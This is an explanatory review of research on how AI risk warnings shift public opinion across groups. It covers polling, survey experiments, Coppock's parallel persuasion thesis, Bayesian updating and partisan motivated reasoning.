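# Who changes their mind when told about AI risk: the unconcerned, the dismissive and the already worried

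## What it means for AI risk information to affect people differently

AI risk information is any message that describes harms artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, from lost jobs to human extinction. Some of the people who receive such messages already worry about AI a great deal, some expect mostly good from it, and some have hardly thought about it. Researchers who study persuasion and risk give several incompatible answers about which of these people change their minds when warned. Ordinary opinion polls cannot settle the dispute because they measure people's current views, not how much a message changes them.

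To measure the shift, researchers run a randomized survey experiment. They recruit a sample, ask about people's backgrounds and existing opinions, and randomly choose who reads the warning. The others read nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions, such as how worried they are about AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the choice is random, readers and non-readers are similar in age, party, temperament and everything else, apart from chance differences. The difference between their average answers therefore estimates the message's effect, called the treatment effect. If readers average 4.6 and non-readers 4.2, the estimated treatment effect is +0.4.

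A subgroup effect is the same subtraction, readers minus non-readers, among people who share a trait, such as Republicans or those who said at the start that AI did not worry them. If the size of the effect varies with a trait, that trait is a moderator. Researchers have to measure it before anyone sees the message. If they asked about general worry only at the end, a reader whom the warning had just alarmed would be counted as "worried", and they would be grouping people by their reaction to the message.

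A trait can predict how worried people are about AI without moderating how they respond to a warning. Chapman University's survey of American fears found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Marketplace's correspondent could not tell from the data whether familiarity breeds trust or whether keen users are optimists to begin with, and neither explanation would show how heavy users respond to a warning. If a warning moved heavy users from 3 to 3.4 on a worry scale and everyone else from 5 to 5.4, use would predict worry but would not moderate the warning's effect. Similarly, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI, but this gap in existing attitudes doesn't show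 whether the two groups would respond differently to a warning.

Trends over time are also a poor guide to whether learning about AI makes people more worried. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the past year. The first increase may not have caused the second, because people were not randomly assigned to learn about AI and much else happened in those years.

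### Four patterns

Suppose a public has two groups of equal size. Before any message, the low group averages 2.5 on a 7-point scale of worry and the high group averages 6.0, a gap of 3.5. A warning could then have any of the following effects.

| Pattern | Effect on low group | Effect on high group | Average effect | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel persuasion | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
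| Convergence | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| Polarization | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.30 | 3.9 |
| Polarization with backfire | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.10 | 4.1 |

In parallel persuasion, both groups move toward the position the message supports by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. Convergence means the gap narrows. Polarization means it widens, which can happen without anyone rejecting the message. In the third row, for example, both groups grow more worried, but by different amounts. Backfire is stronger and means a group moves away from that position, as the low group does in the last row when it falls from 2.5 to 2.3.

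The average effects in the table run from 0.40 down to 0.10, but the size of an average doesn't show whether the two groups moved closer together or further apart. With equal groups, the average is half the sum of the two subgroup effects, while the change in the gap is the high group's effect minus the low group's. An average of 0.35 can come from convergence, as it does here, from +0.35 in each group, from +0.1 in the low group and +0.6 in the high group, or from −0.1 in the low group and +0.8 in the high group. If a study reports only that its warning raised worry by 0.35 points, readers can't tell which of these four patterns occurred.

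### How worried the public is now

Few people in the United States now start near the bottom of the scale of concern about AI. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% chose "more concerned" in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The table of results for the survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the national figure has stayed within two points of 52% since then. Among adults under 30, however, the share kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Concern may also have deepened in ways this question can't detect, since somebody who went from mildly to severely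 concerned would give the same answer both times.

Other pollsters have asked different questions. Gallup asked in May 2026 whether AI does more harm than good. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about the pace of AI development, in a poll that the Los Angeles Times covered in October in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, asked how concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues had 2,519 adults rate the risk of AI for society and for themselves, each on a five-point scale, in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

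| Poll and subject | Least worried | Middle | Most worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: AI in daily life | 9% more excited | 37% equally both | 52% more concerned |
| Gallup: harm and good | 9% more good | 52% equal | 39% more harm |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times: pace | 8% too slow | 27% about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: human survival | 25% not so or not at all concerned | 35% somewhat | 38% very concerned |
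| Eom and colleagues: risk to society | 14.4% bottom two answers | 37.0% | 48.6% top two answers |
| Eom and colleagues: risk to oneself | 41.5% bottom two answers | 34.4% | 24.1% top two answers |

Depending on the question, the least worried group is a twelfth of the country or two fifths of it. Much of this difference comes from whether the question offers a middle answer. Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, but also that many people choose a middle option when they can. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 asked whether AI is good or bad for society without offering a middle option, and 42% answered "good", The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported. Only 2% said "extremely good". If an experiment sorts people beforehand with a question that has no middle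 answer, its "unworried" subgroup will probably include many people who would otherwise have said that AI brings both harm and good. Their response to a warning may be a poor guide to how committed optimists would respond.

The group's size also affects how visible it is in a national average. Quinnipiac's least worried row contains 25% of respondents, including the 11% who said they were not concerned at all. Suppose a warning backfired among those 11%, moving them down by 0.2 points, and moved everyone else up by 0.4. The average effect would be +0.33, and that figure alone would not show that one person in nine had moved down.

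People can say they are concerned about AI without worrying about it much in daily life. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. A YouGov poll from around the same time found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. These levels are surely out of date, since the Rethink Priorities survey came just before or during the jump in Pew's series, but the gap still illustrates the difference between concern and daily worry. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person may report concern because the outcome seems likely, because it would be terrible, or because thinking about it makes them anxious. A warning could change any one of these without changing the others.

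### Classes of risk perception

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorts 5,255 adults by their answers to nine questions together, rather than one at a time. The questions come from a Pew survey of August 2024. Six asked how concerned people were about particular harms: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, weaker human connection and job loss. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, how much they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation goes far enough.

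Their method, latent class analysis, starts from the assumption that the population is a mixture of a few hidden types. Each type *k* makes up a share π*ₖ* of the public and has its own probability ρ of giving each answer to each question. Within a type, the answers to different questions are independent of one another. The probability of one person's complete set of answers is then

P(y₁, …, y₉) = Σₖ πₖ · ρ₁ₖ(y₁) · ρ₂ₖ(y₂) · … · ρ₉ₖ(y₉)

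and a computer looks for the shares and probabilities under which the answers that people actually gave are most likely.

Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes. The largest, Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), usually answered "very concerned" about each harm. In the Extreme Alarm class (29.1%), the chance of answering "extremely concerned" ranged from 74% for job loss to 94% for impersonation and for misuse of personal information. People who already give that answer cannot give a higher one if a warning alarms them further. Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) mostly said "somewhat concerned". Their name can mislead because many of them doubt AI itself, and 46% of the class would not trust it with important decisions. The remaining 10.6%, the AI Ambivalent, were the least concerned.

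The paper presents the four classes as different in kind rather than degree, which is doubtful for three of them. Those three consist of people who answer "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" to everything, so they seem to differ mainly in degree. The model also assumes that answers are unrelated within each class, but answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions remained related, which Rafe and colleagues attribute largely to the answer format that the six concern questions share. The choice of four classes was also partly a judgment. The fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried, but they stopped at four because the five-class model would have included a class with only 1.5% of the sample. The classes are still useful, but more as a rough guide to how strongly people answer than as evidence of four distinct kinds of American.

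Background traits only weakly predict which group a person belongs to. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and people over 65 had about half the odds of those aged 30 to 49. But all the traits in the model together, including age, gender, education, income, race and party, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means that the traits do not improve the prediction at all. An experimenter who wants to know how unworried people respond therefore has to ask about worry directly rather than infer it from demographics.

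### The unconcerned and the dismissive

Even when asked directly, two different kinds of people answer "not concerned" about AI. Some have never thought much about its dangers and know of no reason to be concerned. Others know the warnings, have considered them and think they are wrong. "Unconcerned" better describes the first group, and "dismissive" the second. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" according to The Pulse of NH, is dismissive in this sense, because he must have come across the warnings to call them that.

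The least concerned class in the Pew data, the AI Ambivalent, does not separate the unconcerned from the dismissive. In this class, 44% were more excited than concerned and 38% trusted AI with important decisions, while answers about particular harms were spread across the scale. Rafe and colleagues read this as genuine uncertainty. It looks at least as much like a mix of enthusiasts and people without a settled view, and none of the nine questions asked how much anyone had heard or thought about AI. In an earlier study using 2020 data, Bao and colleagues found a class they labeled indifferent, which made up 6.6% of the sample, but indifference too can come from ignorance or considered judgment.

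Pew's question on employment does somewhat better at separating people who disagree with a warning from people who have no opinion. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected not much difference, and 14% were not sure. The 15% who expected more jobs or not much difference hold a view at odds with the usual warning. The split is imperfect, because a person can be unsure after long thought, but it suggests that the two groups may be about the same size. Suppose a warning moves the unconcerned by +0.6 and the dismissive by −0.2. A study that pooled equal numbers of both would report an average of +0.2, which would make "low-worry respondents" seem mildly receptive even though that describes neither group.

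For the larger risks, it is unclear how many unworried people have never heard the arguments and how many have heard and rejected them. Gallup found that 70% of respondents claimed some knowledge of AI, which suggests that only a minority are completely unfamiliar with it, but respondents were rating their own knowledge, and of AI in general rather than of arguments about its dangers. Rethink Priorities cautioned in 2023 that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that surveys might be collecting pseudo-opinions, answers people give only because they were asked. To tell the two groups apart, experimenters need to ask people before the warning what they have already heard and what they thought of it.

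Accounts of who changes their mind about AI risk differ over which traits matter and in which direction. One account is that all kinds of people shift towards a message by about the same amount, so a warning about AI raises everyone's worry and leaves the differences between groups about as large as before. Another is that partisans will accept or reject a warning according to their party's position, because of motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to keep. Some researchers expect the widest split among people who know the most science, because they are the most skilled at defending what their own group believes. Others expect dismissive people to become more dismissive, because a warning that feels like pressure can provoke reactance, a mixture of anger and counter-arguing in defense of one's freedom to decide. The last account is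 that prior awareness matters most, so people who have never heard the arguments can still change their views a lot, while people who have already weighed them will mostly keep their views, whichever side they took.

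## The view that all groups move in the same direction by similar amounts

The political scientist Alexander Coppock makes the fullest case that groups move together in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, they change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount.

In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock distinguished a strong and a weak form of the thesis. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everybody, which he concedes is false. A big enough experiment would distinguish a 3-point shift among Democrats from a 5-point shift among Republicans, though he thinks such differences seldom matter politically. The weak form is only that messages don't backfire. He found no backfire in his own experiments but accepts that it has probably happened elsewhere. He mostly defends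 a claim between the two, that information moves all groups in the same direction by similar amounts.

The thesis covers what Coppock calls persuasive information, meaning arguments and evidence about an issue. It leaves out group cues, which tell people what their own side or the other side thinks, and people's feelings about the message or the messenger. In his example, a progressive whose uncle rants about immigration at Thanksgiving likes him far less afterwards but is a little more willing to spend money on border security. Similarly, someone could call an AI warning hysterical and still report more worry than they would have without it. Asking people whether they found a warning convincing therefore doesn't measure whether it changed their views.

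### The experiments behind the claim

Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested a newspaper column in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. They recruited about 1,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and a separate sample of policy professionals. Among people who didn't read the column, Republicans and Democrats differed by more than a point on a 7-point scale in the MTurk sample and by about 2.5 points in the professional sample. In both samples, the column moved both parties toward the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

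Most messages have a smaller effect. Coppock estimates that an op-ed, video advertisement or research summary usually shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). After ten days, a third to a half of the effect remains. By the 2021 draft of the book, Coppock had assembled 23 persuasion experiments, some his own and others reanalyses or repeats of earlier work, on subjects including free trade, immigration, drone strikes, the Patriot Act and income inequality.

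Backfire should be most likely when people see evidence against a view they already hold. Guess and Coppock (2018) tested this in three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* In each, they surveyed people about their views, then invited them back for a second survey and randomly assigned what each person saw.

The first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after the mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs, presented as findings from an academic article, in which gun control reduced deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs showing the opposite, and the rest saw no graphs. In the second experiment, 1,169 MTurk workers watched two videos that both favored raising the minimum wage, both opposed it, or took opposite sides. In the third, 686 participants, according to the paper's *Errata*, each read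 two invented research reports on whether the death penalty deters crime.

The table shows estimated effects, adjusted for background traits. "Supporters" are people who already favored stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or the death penalty. The minimum wage effects are relative to people who saw one video from each side. The death penalty effects are per report.

| Outcome | Message | Opponents | Supporters |
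|---|---|---|---|
| Gun policy index | For | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| | Against | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Wants stricter gun laws | For | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | For | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| | Against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Favors a raise (1 to 7) | For | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| | Against | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Favors death penalty (1 to 7) | For | +0.07 | +0.01 |
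| | Against | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Believes it deters crime (1 to 7) | For | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Against | −0.20 | −0.36 |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 are in the direction of the message, and the exception, +0.04 on the gun policy index, is too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence against widespread backfire but weaker evidence that all groups move equally. Replacing two reports against the death penalty with two in favor raised support for it by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents, a difference Guess and Coppock found to be significant. Yet the same reports moved both groups' belief in deterrence by about one point, so people can evidently change their beliefs about a fact by the same amount and their policy views by different amounts.

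People whose view the message contradicts usually shift more than people who already agree with it. Leaving aside the gun policy index, which barely changed, this is true of nine of the ten pairs in the table. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, and some of the pattern may come from the answer scales, since 93% of supporters in the gun experiment already wanted stricter laws and could hardly move up. The exception fits that explanation. People could name any minimum wage up to $25, which left supporters plenty of room to move up, and videos in favor of a raise moved them more than they moved opponents. Depending on the minimum-wage question, the same videos narrowed or widened the gap between the groups.

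A subgroup that moves the right way on average could still include people who move the wrong way. Guess and Coppock admit this and offer a partial check. If a message pushes some people up and others down, answers should be more spread out than in the comparison group. They were not in the gun experiment. In the minimum-wage experiment, answers were more spread out after one mixed pair of videos than after videos with no argument, but this would also happen if everyone moved the right way and some moved further than others.

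### How much effects vary between kinds of people

If people respond alike, it should matter little whom researchers recruit. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) tested this in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, using 27 experiments that had each been run on both a nationally representative sample and an MTurk sample. They split participants into 16 subgroups by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology, and compared each subgroup's treatment effect in the two samples.

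The original and MTurk estimates differed significantly in 59 of 393 pairs of subgroup effects, or 15%. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some of them are probably real. But no subgroup effect was significant in one direction in the original and significant in the opposite direction on MTurk.

That agreement has two possible explanations. All subgroups may respond alike, or they may respond differently in a pattern that repeats from sample to sample, so that women, for example, reliably move more than men in a particular experiment. To decide between these, Coppock and colleagues checked whether the subgroups that moved most in each original experiment also moved most on MTurk. Mostly they didn't. The subgroup effects were close to the experiment's overall average, and their ranking looked largely like noise. Coppock and colleagues concluded that effects generalized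 because they varied little between subgroups.

The article gives a total of 101,745 survey responses, but the analyses use 69,599 observations. The paper's *Errata* explain that the larger figure counts some people several times and includes others who were never in the relevant experiment. For AI, the choice of traits is a bigger limitation, because none of the six measures how worried people already were about the subject or whether they had met the arguments before. The study therefore suggests that men and women respond similarly, as do graduates and non-graduates, but it doesn't test whether the unconcerned and the dismissive differ.

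### The Bayesian argument

In his doctoral dissertation, Coppock (2016) started from a theory of why people with opposed views might respond alike. It treats them as Bayesians, people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence, and asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This second quantity is the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest in odds:

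odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose several readers see a warning that they all think is twice as likely to appear if AI will cause a major disaster as if it won't. Each of them doubles their odds that it will.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 2 to 49 | 3.9% | +1.9 points |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | +8.2 points |
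| 60% | 3 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 75.0% | +15.0 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | +4.7 points |

Everyone's estimate rises, because multiplying any odds by a number above 1 increases them. The readers who began at 10% and 60% still disagree afterwards, but neither is being unreasonable. They gave the evidence the same weight but started from different estimates.

However, these shifts are equal only in log-odds, where doubling the odds adds the same amount for everyone. In percentage points, the reader at 60% moves almost twice as far as the reader at 10%, and the gap between them grows from 50 points to about 57. The gap between the readers at 10% and 90% shrinks from 80 points to about 77. So even when everyone reasons in the same way, survey answers given as percentages can look like polarization or convergence.

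Repeated evidence should eventually make such readers' views converge. Ten independent warnings of this strength would multiply the odds by 1,024, taking the reader at 10% to about 99% and the reader at 2% to about 95%. Real warnings are seldom independent, since many repeat the same argument. Coppock recounts a long dispute among political scientists about convergence. Larry Bartels argued that Democrats and Republicans who move in parallel for years must be biased, because unbiased learners would end up agreeing. John Bullock replied that this follows only if the thing they are learning about stays the same.

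Another common Bayesian model predicts convergence from the first message. Here people hold a best guess on a scale, with some uncertainty, and the message supplies another estimate. They then take a weighted average of the two:

change = *w* × (message's estimate − prior guess)

The weight *w* is larger when the message is precise and the person is unsure. If a warning implies a worry level of 6 and everybody gives it a weight of 0.1, a person at 2 moves up by 0.4 and a person at 5 by only 0.1. For both to move by the same amount, the person at 2 would have to give the warning a quarter of the weight the other person does, perhaps because they were more certain of their view. Bayesian reasoning therefore produces parallel persuasion only under some assumptions about what people know and how sure they are.

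The assumption most likely to fail for AI warnings is that everyone finds the source equally reliable. For example, three people might all put the chance of disaster at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and read the same warning from the head of an AI company, but differ in how reliable they find the source.

- One thinks company heads are three times as likely to issue such a warning if the danger is real. Her odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.
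- Another thinks they would issue it in any case, to make their products sound powerful. His likelihood ratio is 1, and he stays at 20%.
- The last suspects that companies talk about disaster mainly when there is nothing to worry about, and uses a ratio of two thirds. She falls to 14%.

All three have applied the rule correctly. Coppock gives a similar example of climate skeptics who think scientists would report warming whether or not it was happening. They put the probability of such a report at 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it isn't, so reading it raises their estimate of the probability that climate change is real from 1% to only 1.01%.

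Because likelihood ratios can differ without limit between people, Bayes' rule is compatible with any pattern, including backfire. Coppock acknowledges this and concludes only that, if people are Bayesians, his results suggest they judge evidence in similar ways. The results also don't show that people reason without bias. Andrew Little, one of his critics, suggests in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) that motivated reasoning may be what stops the gaps between groups from closing. If so, parallel movement could be a sign of bias.

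### Recent tests with AI as the persuader

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 in which GPT-4 argued against participants' existing positions, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, some read a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model. In these conversations, the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws out people's own reasons for change.

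All four approaches moved people toward the other side, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Tailoring and conversation were not clearly better than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. If different people needed very different arguments to change their minds, tailoring should have helped more. But Argyle and colleagues gave everyone a message they disagreed with, so the results don't establish whether people who already agreed would have moved as far.

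*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. In its experiments, a chatbot talked with supporters of either side in an American, Canadian or Polish election and argued for one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot. A pro-Trump chatbot raised the share for Donald Trump by 1.4 points. Neither change differed significantly between Harris supporters and Trump supporters. The changes were larger in Canada, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, and again did not differ significantly between the two candidates' supporters. When the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points, which fits Coppock's view that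 much of the persuasive effect comes from information.

The groups look much less alike on other outcomes in the same American experiment. Shifts in how strongly people preferred one candidate to the other came mostly from those who had favored the opponent of the chatbot's candidate. Gains in people's stated likelihood of voting came mostly from those who already supported the chatbot's candidate. Lin and colleagues suggest that these patterns may have combined to produce similar changes in vote choice in both groups. If so, the similarity came from two different responses, which a study that measured only vote choice would have missed.

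### Messages about AI

Experiments on AI risk information have mostly tested whether messages work on average. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about existential risk, about immediate harms such as biased systems, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of human extinction doesn't draw attention away from present problems. This result covers the public as a whole and doesn't show how different groups responded.

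Longer texts can shift views of AI too. In May 2024 another team surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI could improve medicine, make streets safer and personalize teaching, and the other described the harm it could do in the same areas. The articles influenced both what people expected from AI and how far they supported its development. The team asked about AI only after the articles, so the experiment can't show whether optimists and pessimists responded differently. A single sentence does much less. Bingaman and colleagues found in 2021 that 55% of people supported AI development after reading one that mentioned the end of humanity, compared with 58% of those who read nothing.

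These are average effects, so the support for parallel persuasion on AI rests mainly on an analogy with taxes, guns and elections. The analogy may be poor, since many people have held opinions on those subjects for decades but have had only a few years to form one about AI.

### Whether a missing difference means equality

Much of the case for similar effects rests on tests that found no significant difference between groups. Such a result can mean that the groups respond alike, or that the study was too imprecise to detect a difference. In the American chatbot experiment, the estimated difference between Harris and Trump supporters in their response to the pro-Harris chatbot was only 0.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.0 points in one direction to 1.7 in the other. With camps of equal size and an average shift of 2.1 points, the data are consistent with both camps moving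 equally, but also with one moving nearly three times as far as the other (3.1 points against 1.1).

Coppock and colleagues, who defend this view, accept that larger samples would reveal differences, and they explicitly decline to treat their nonsignificant tests as proof of equality. But they argue that a difference can't be very big if only an enormous sample can detect it. This is persuasive for the broad demographic groups they studied, where dozens of experiments gave consistent results. It is less persuasive for small groups, such as people who dismiss AI risk, because a study with few of them could miss even a large difference.

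An equivalence test would answer the question more directly. Researchers decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 0.1 points on a 7-point worry scale, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If it does, they have positive evidence of similarity. By this test, the chatbot result is inconclusive unless one is willing to ignore a 2-point gap, which is about as large as the effect itself.

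Coppock also points out that "the same amount" depends on the scale. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. But Republicans began much lower, so in relative terms their support grew more, by 90% compared with 70% for Democrats. Likewise, two groups can undergo the same underlying change of mind but show different changes on a survey question. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the thesis over a modest difference, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, because someone could use the same reasoning to excuse a large difference. John Sides, another of the critics in *Conversation Among Critics*, asks whether persuasion would still count as parallel if Democrats moved two or three times as far as Republicans. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters' attitudes did move three times as far as opponents'.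 The evidence firmly establishes that groups usually move in the same direction, but it is much less certain how similar the amounts are.

Sides also doubts that the experiments resemble politics outside them, where opinion on many issues has polarized. Coppock's draft gives the example of abortion, on which Republicans and Democrats held nearly identical views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved apart. Little sees no contradiction, because partisans who follow different media receive different information and could move apart even if they would respond identically to the same article. Group cues are another possible explanation, but Coppock's thesis does not cover them. A warning about AI that reaches people through a party leader or a partisan news channel includes a group cue as well as an argument, so experiments on arguments alone are a poor guide to its effect.

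## The view that partisans accept or reject AI warnings along party lines

A warning about AI usually comes with some sign of who supports it. According to the theory of partisan motivated reasoning, whether people accept the warning or look for faults in it can depend on that sign. Under this theory, if Democratic leaders campaigned for AI safety and Republican leaders ridiculed it, the same warning would make Democrats more worried but have little effect on Republicans, or even make them less worried.

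### The theory and its main experiment

The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, assume that all reasoning has a motive. Accuracy goals lead people to look for the right answer, and partisan goals lead them to defend an answer they already prefer. An engineer who loves AI and would hate to think it dangerous has a partisan goal in this sense, even if no political party is involved. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair but don't notice how strongly their feelings influence them, because liking or disliking comes to mind before any conscious thought about the subject.

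They predict three biases:

- In the prior attitude effect, people judge arguments for their own side to be stronger than arguments against it.
- In disconfirmation bias, they spend more time and effort picking holes in arguments they disagree with.
- In confirmation bias, they choose to read sources they expect to agree with.

All three leave people remembering more support for their view than opposition to it. Taber and Lodge therefore expect people to become more extreme even after reading equal amounts from both sides. They expect this most from people who feel strongly, because they have the motive, and from people who know a lot about politics, because they have counterarguments ready.

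Two nearly identical experiments tested these predictions on 262 students at Stony Brook University, using arguments about affirmative action and gun control. In one task, each student could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party. In the other task, on the other issue, students rated the strength of four arguments for each side while a computer secretly timed their reading. The instructions repeatedly told students to be objective. Students stated their own position before and after each task, and took a 17-question quiz on politics.

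Students favored their own side's arguments. The table shows how much of the variation in their ratings their prior position accounted for.

| Issue and experiment | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first | 23% | 8% | 53% |
| Affirmative action, second | 28% | 26% | 32% |
| Gun control, first | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Gun control, second | 20% | 2% | 33% |

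Each third contained only 17 to 24 students, so the individual figures are rough, but prior opinion mattered more among the knowledgeable in all four rows. The most knowledgeable students, and those with the strongest opinions, also spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. Students in the second experiment wrote down more thoughts about opposing arguments than about ones they agreed with, and almost all their thoughts about opposing arguments were hostile. On the board of hidden arguments, the most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time.

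To find out whether students became more extreme, Taber and Lodge fitted a line to their positions before and after each task:

position after = *a* + *b* × position before

If *b* is 1, two students end as far apart as they began, and if it is greater than 1, they end further apart. Among students who rated arguments on affirmative action, *b* was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third, so the differences between them grew by about a quarter. Students who had handled the arguments most one-sidedly also moved apart, while the most even-handed didn't.

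This is good evidence that people judge arguments by their own opinions, but weaker evidence that the arguments pushed their opinions further apart, because every student saw arguments and there was no comparison group that only answered the questions twice. Thinking about gun control for a few minutes might be enough to make someone's answers more extreme. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, which randomly assigned people research reports to read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

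Taber and Lodge anticipated this kind of result. They blame earlier failures to find polarization partly on materials that aroused too little feeling, and they took their own arguments from interest groups. If they are right, experiments using sober summaries of AI risk will underestimate how much a heated campaign would divide people. But they also accept that strong, credible evidence can persuade even committed people, so their theory doesn't imply that warnings always fail to persuade the other side.

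### Why party lines would need party leaders

Taber and Lodge sorted students by their position on the issue, not by party. Position and party overlap heavily on gun control, because the parties have fought over it for decades. They may not overlap at all on a new subject such as AI, because Republicans can't defend their party's position before they know what it is.

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) treat arguments and party cues as perhaps the two kinds of information people use most in making political decisions. The party-line view depends on the cues coming first. Leaders take opposing sides, their followers adopt those positions, and only then do the followers start to see new evidence as a threat or a comfort. A warning issued while both parties are undecided should therefore affect their voters about equally, but the same warning should divide them a few years later if their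 leaders have split by then.

Even without party influence, people who have formed a clear first opinion of a new technology can interpret later facts in light of it. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen argued this in 2011, based on research on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Applied to AI, this suggests that enthusiasts and pessimists could start to interpret the same incident differently well before Republicans and Democrats do. The order of events would also matter, because someone whose first impression of AI came from a party leader would interpret later warnings through that impression.

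### Whether the cause is motive or trust

People may reject a warning from the other party because they don't want it to be true, or because they honestly think the source is unreliable. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that the two most common experimental designs can't separate these explanations. In one, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but the researchers vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's party. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it.

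Both designs are meant to change only people's motives. But a study's conclusion also gives people a reason to revise their opinion of the study, and an endorsement gives them information about who finds the claim convincing. Suppose two readers, neither of whom cares which answer is true, see a study that concludes AI is dangerous. Before seeing the conclusion, both think there is a 50% chance the study is sound. A sound study would get the answer right 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time.

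| | Reader who expects danger | Reader who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI is dangerous, before | 80% | 20% |
| Probability that the study is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the study is sound, after | 60% | 34% |
| Probability that AI is dangerous, after | 90% | 37% |

The doubter expects a sound study to reach this conclusion only 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and a flawed one to reach it 50% of the time, so the doubter takes the conclusion as evidence of a flaw and thinks less of the study. Probability alone produces this lower rating, which looks just like the prior attitude effect. The study still makes both readers more worried. People can therefore rate a warning differently and still move in the same direction, which reconciles many of Taber and Lodge's ratings with Coppock's evidence of parallel movement.

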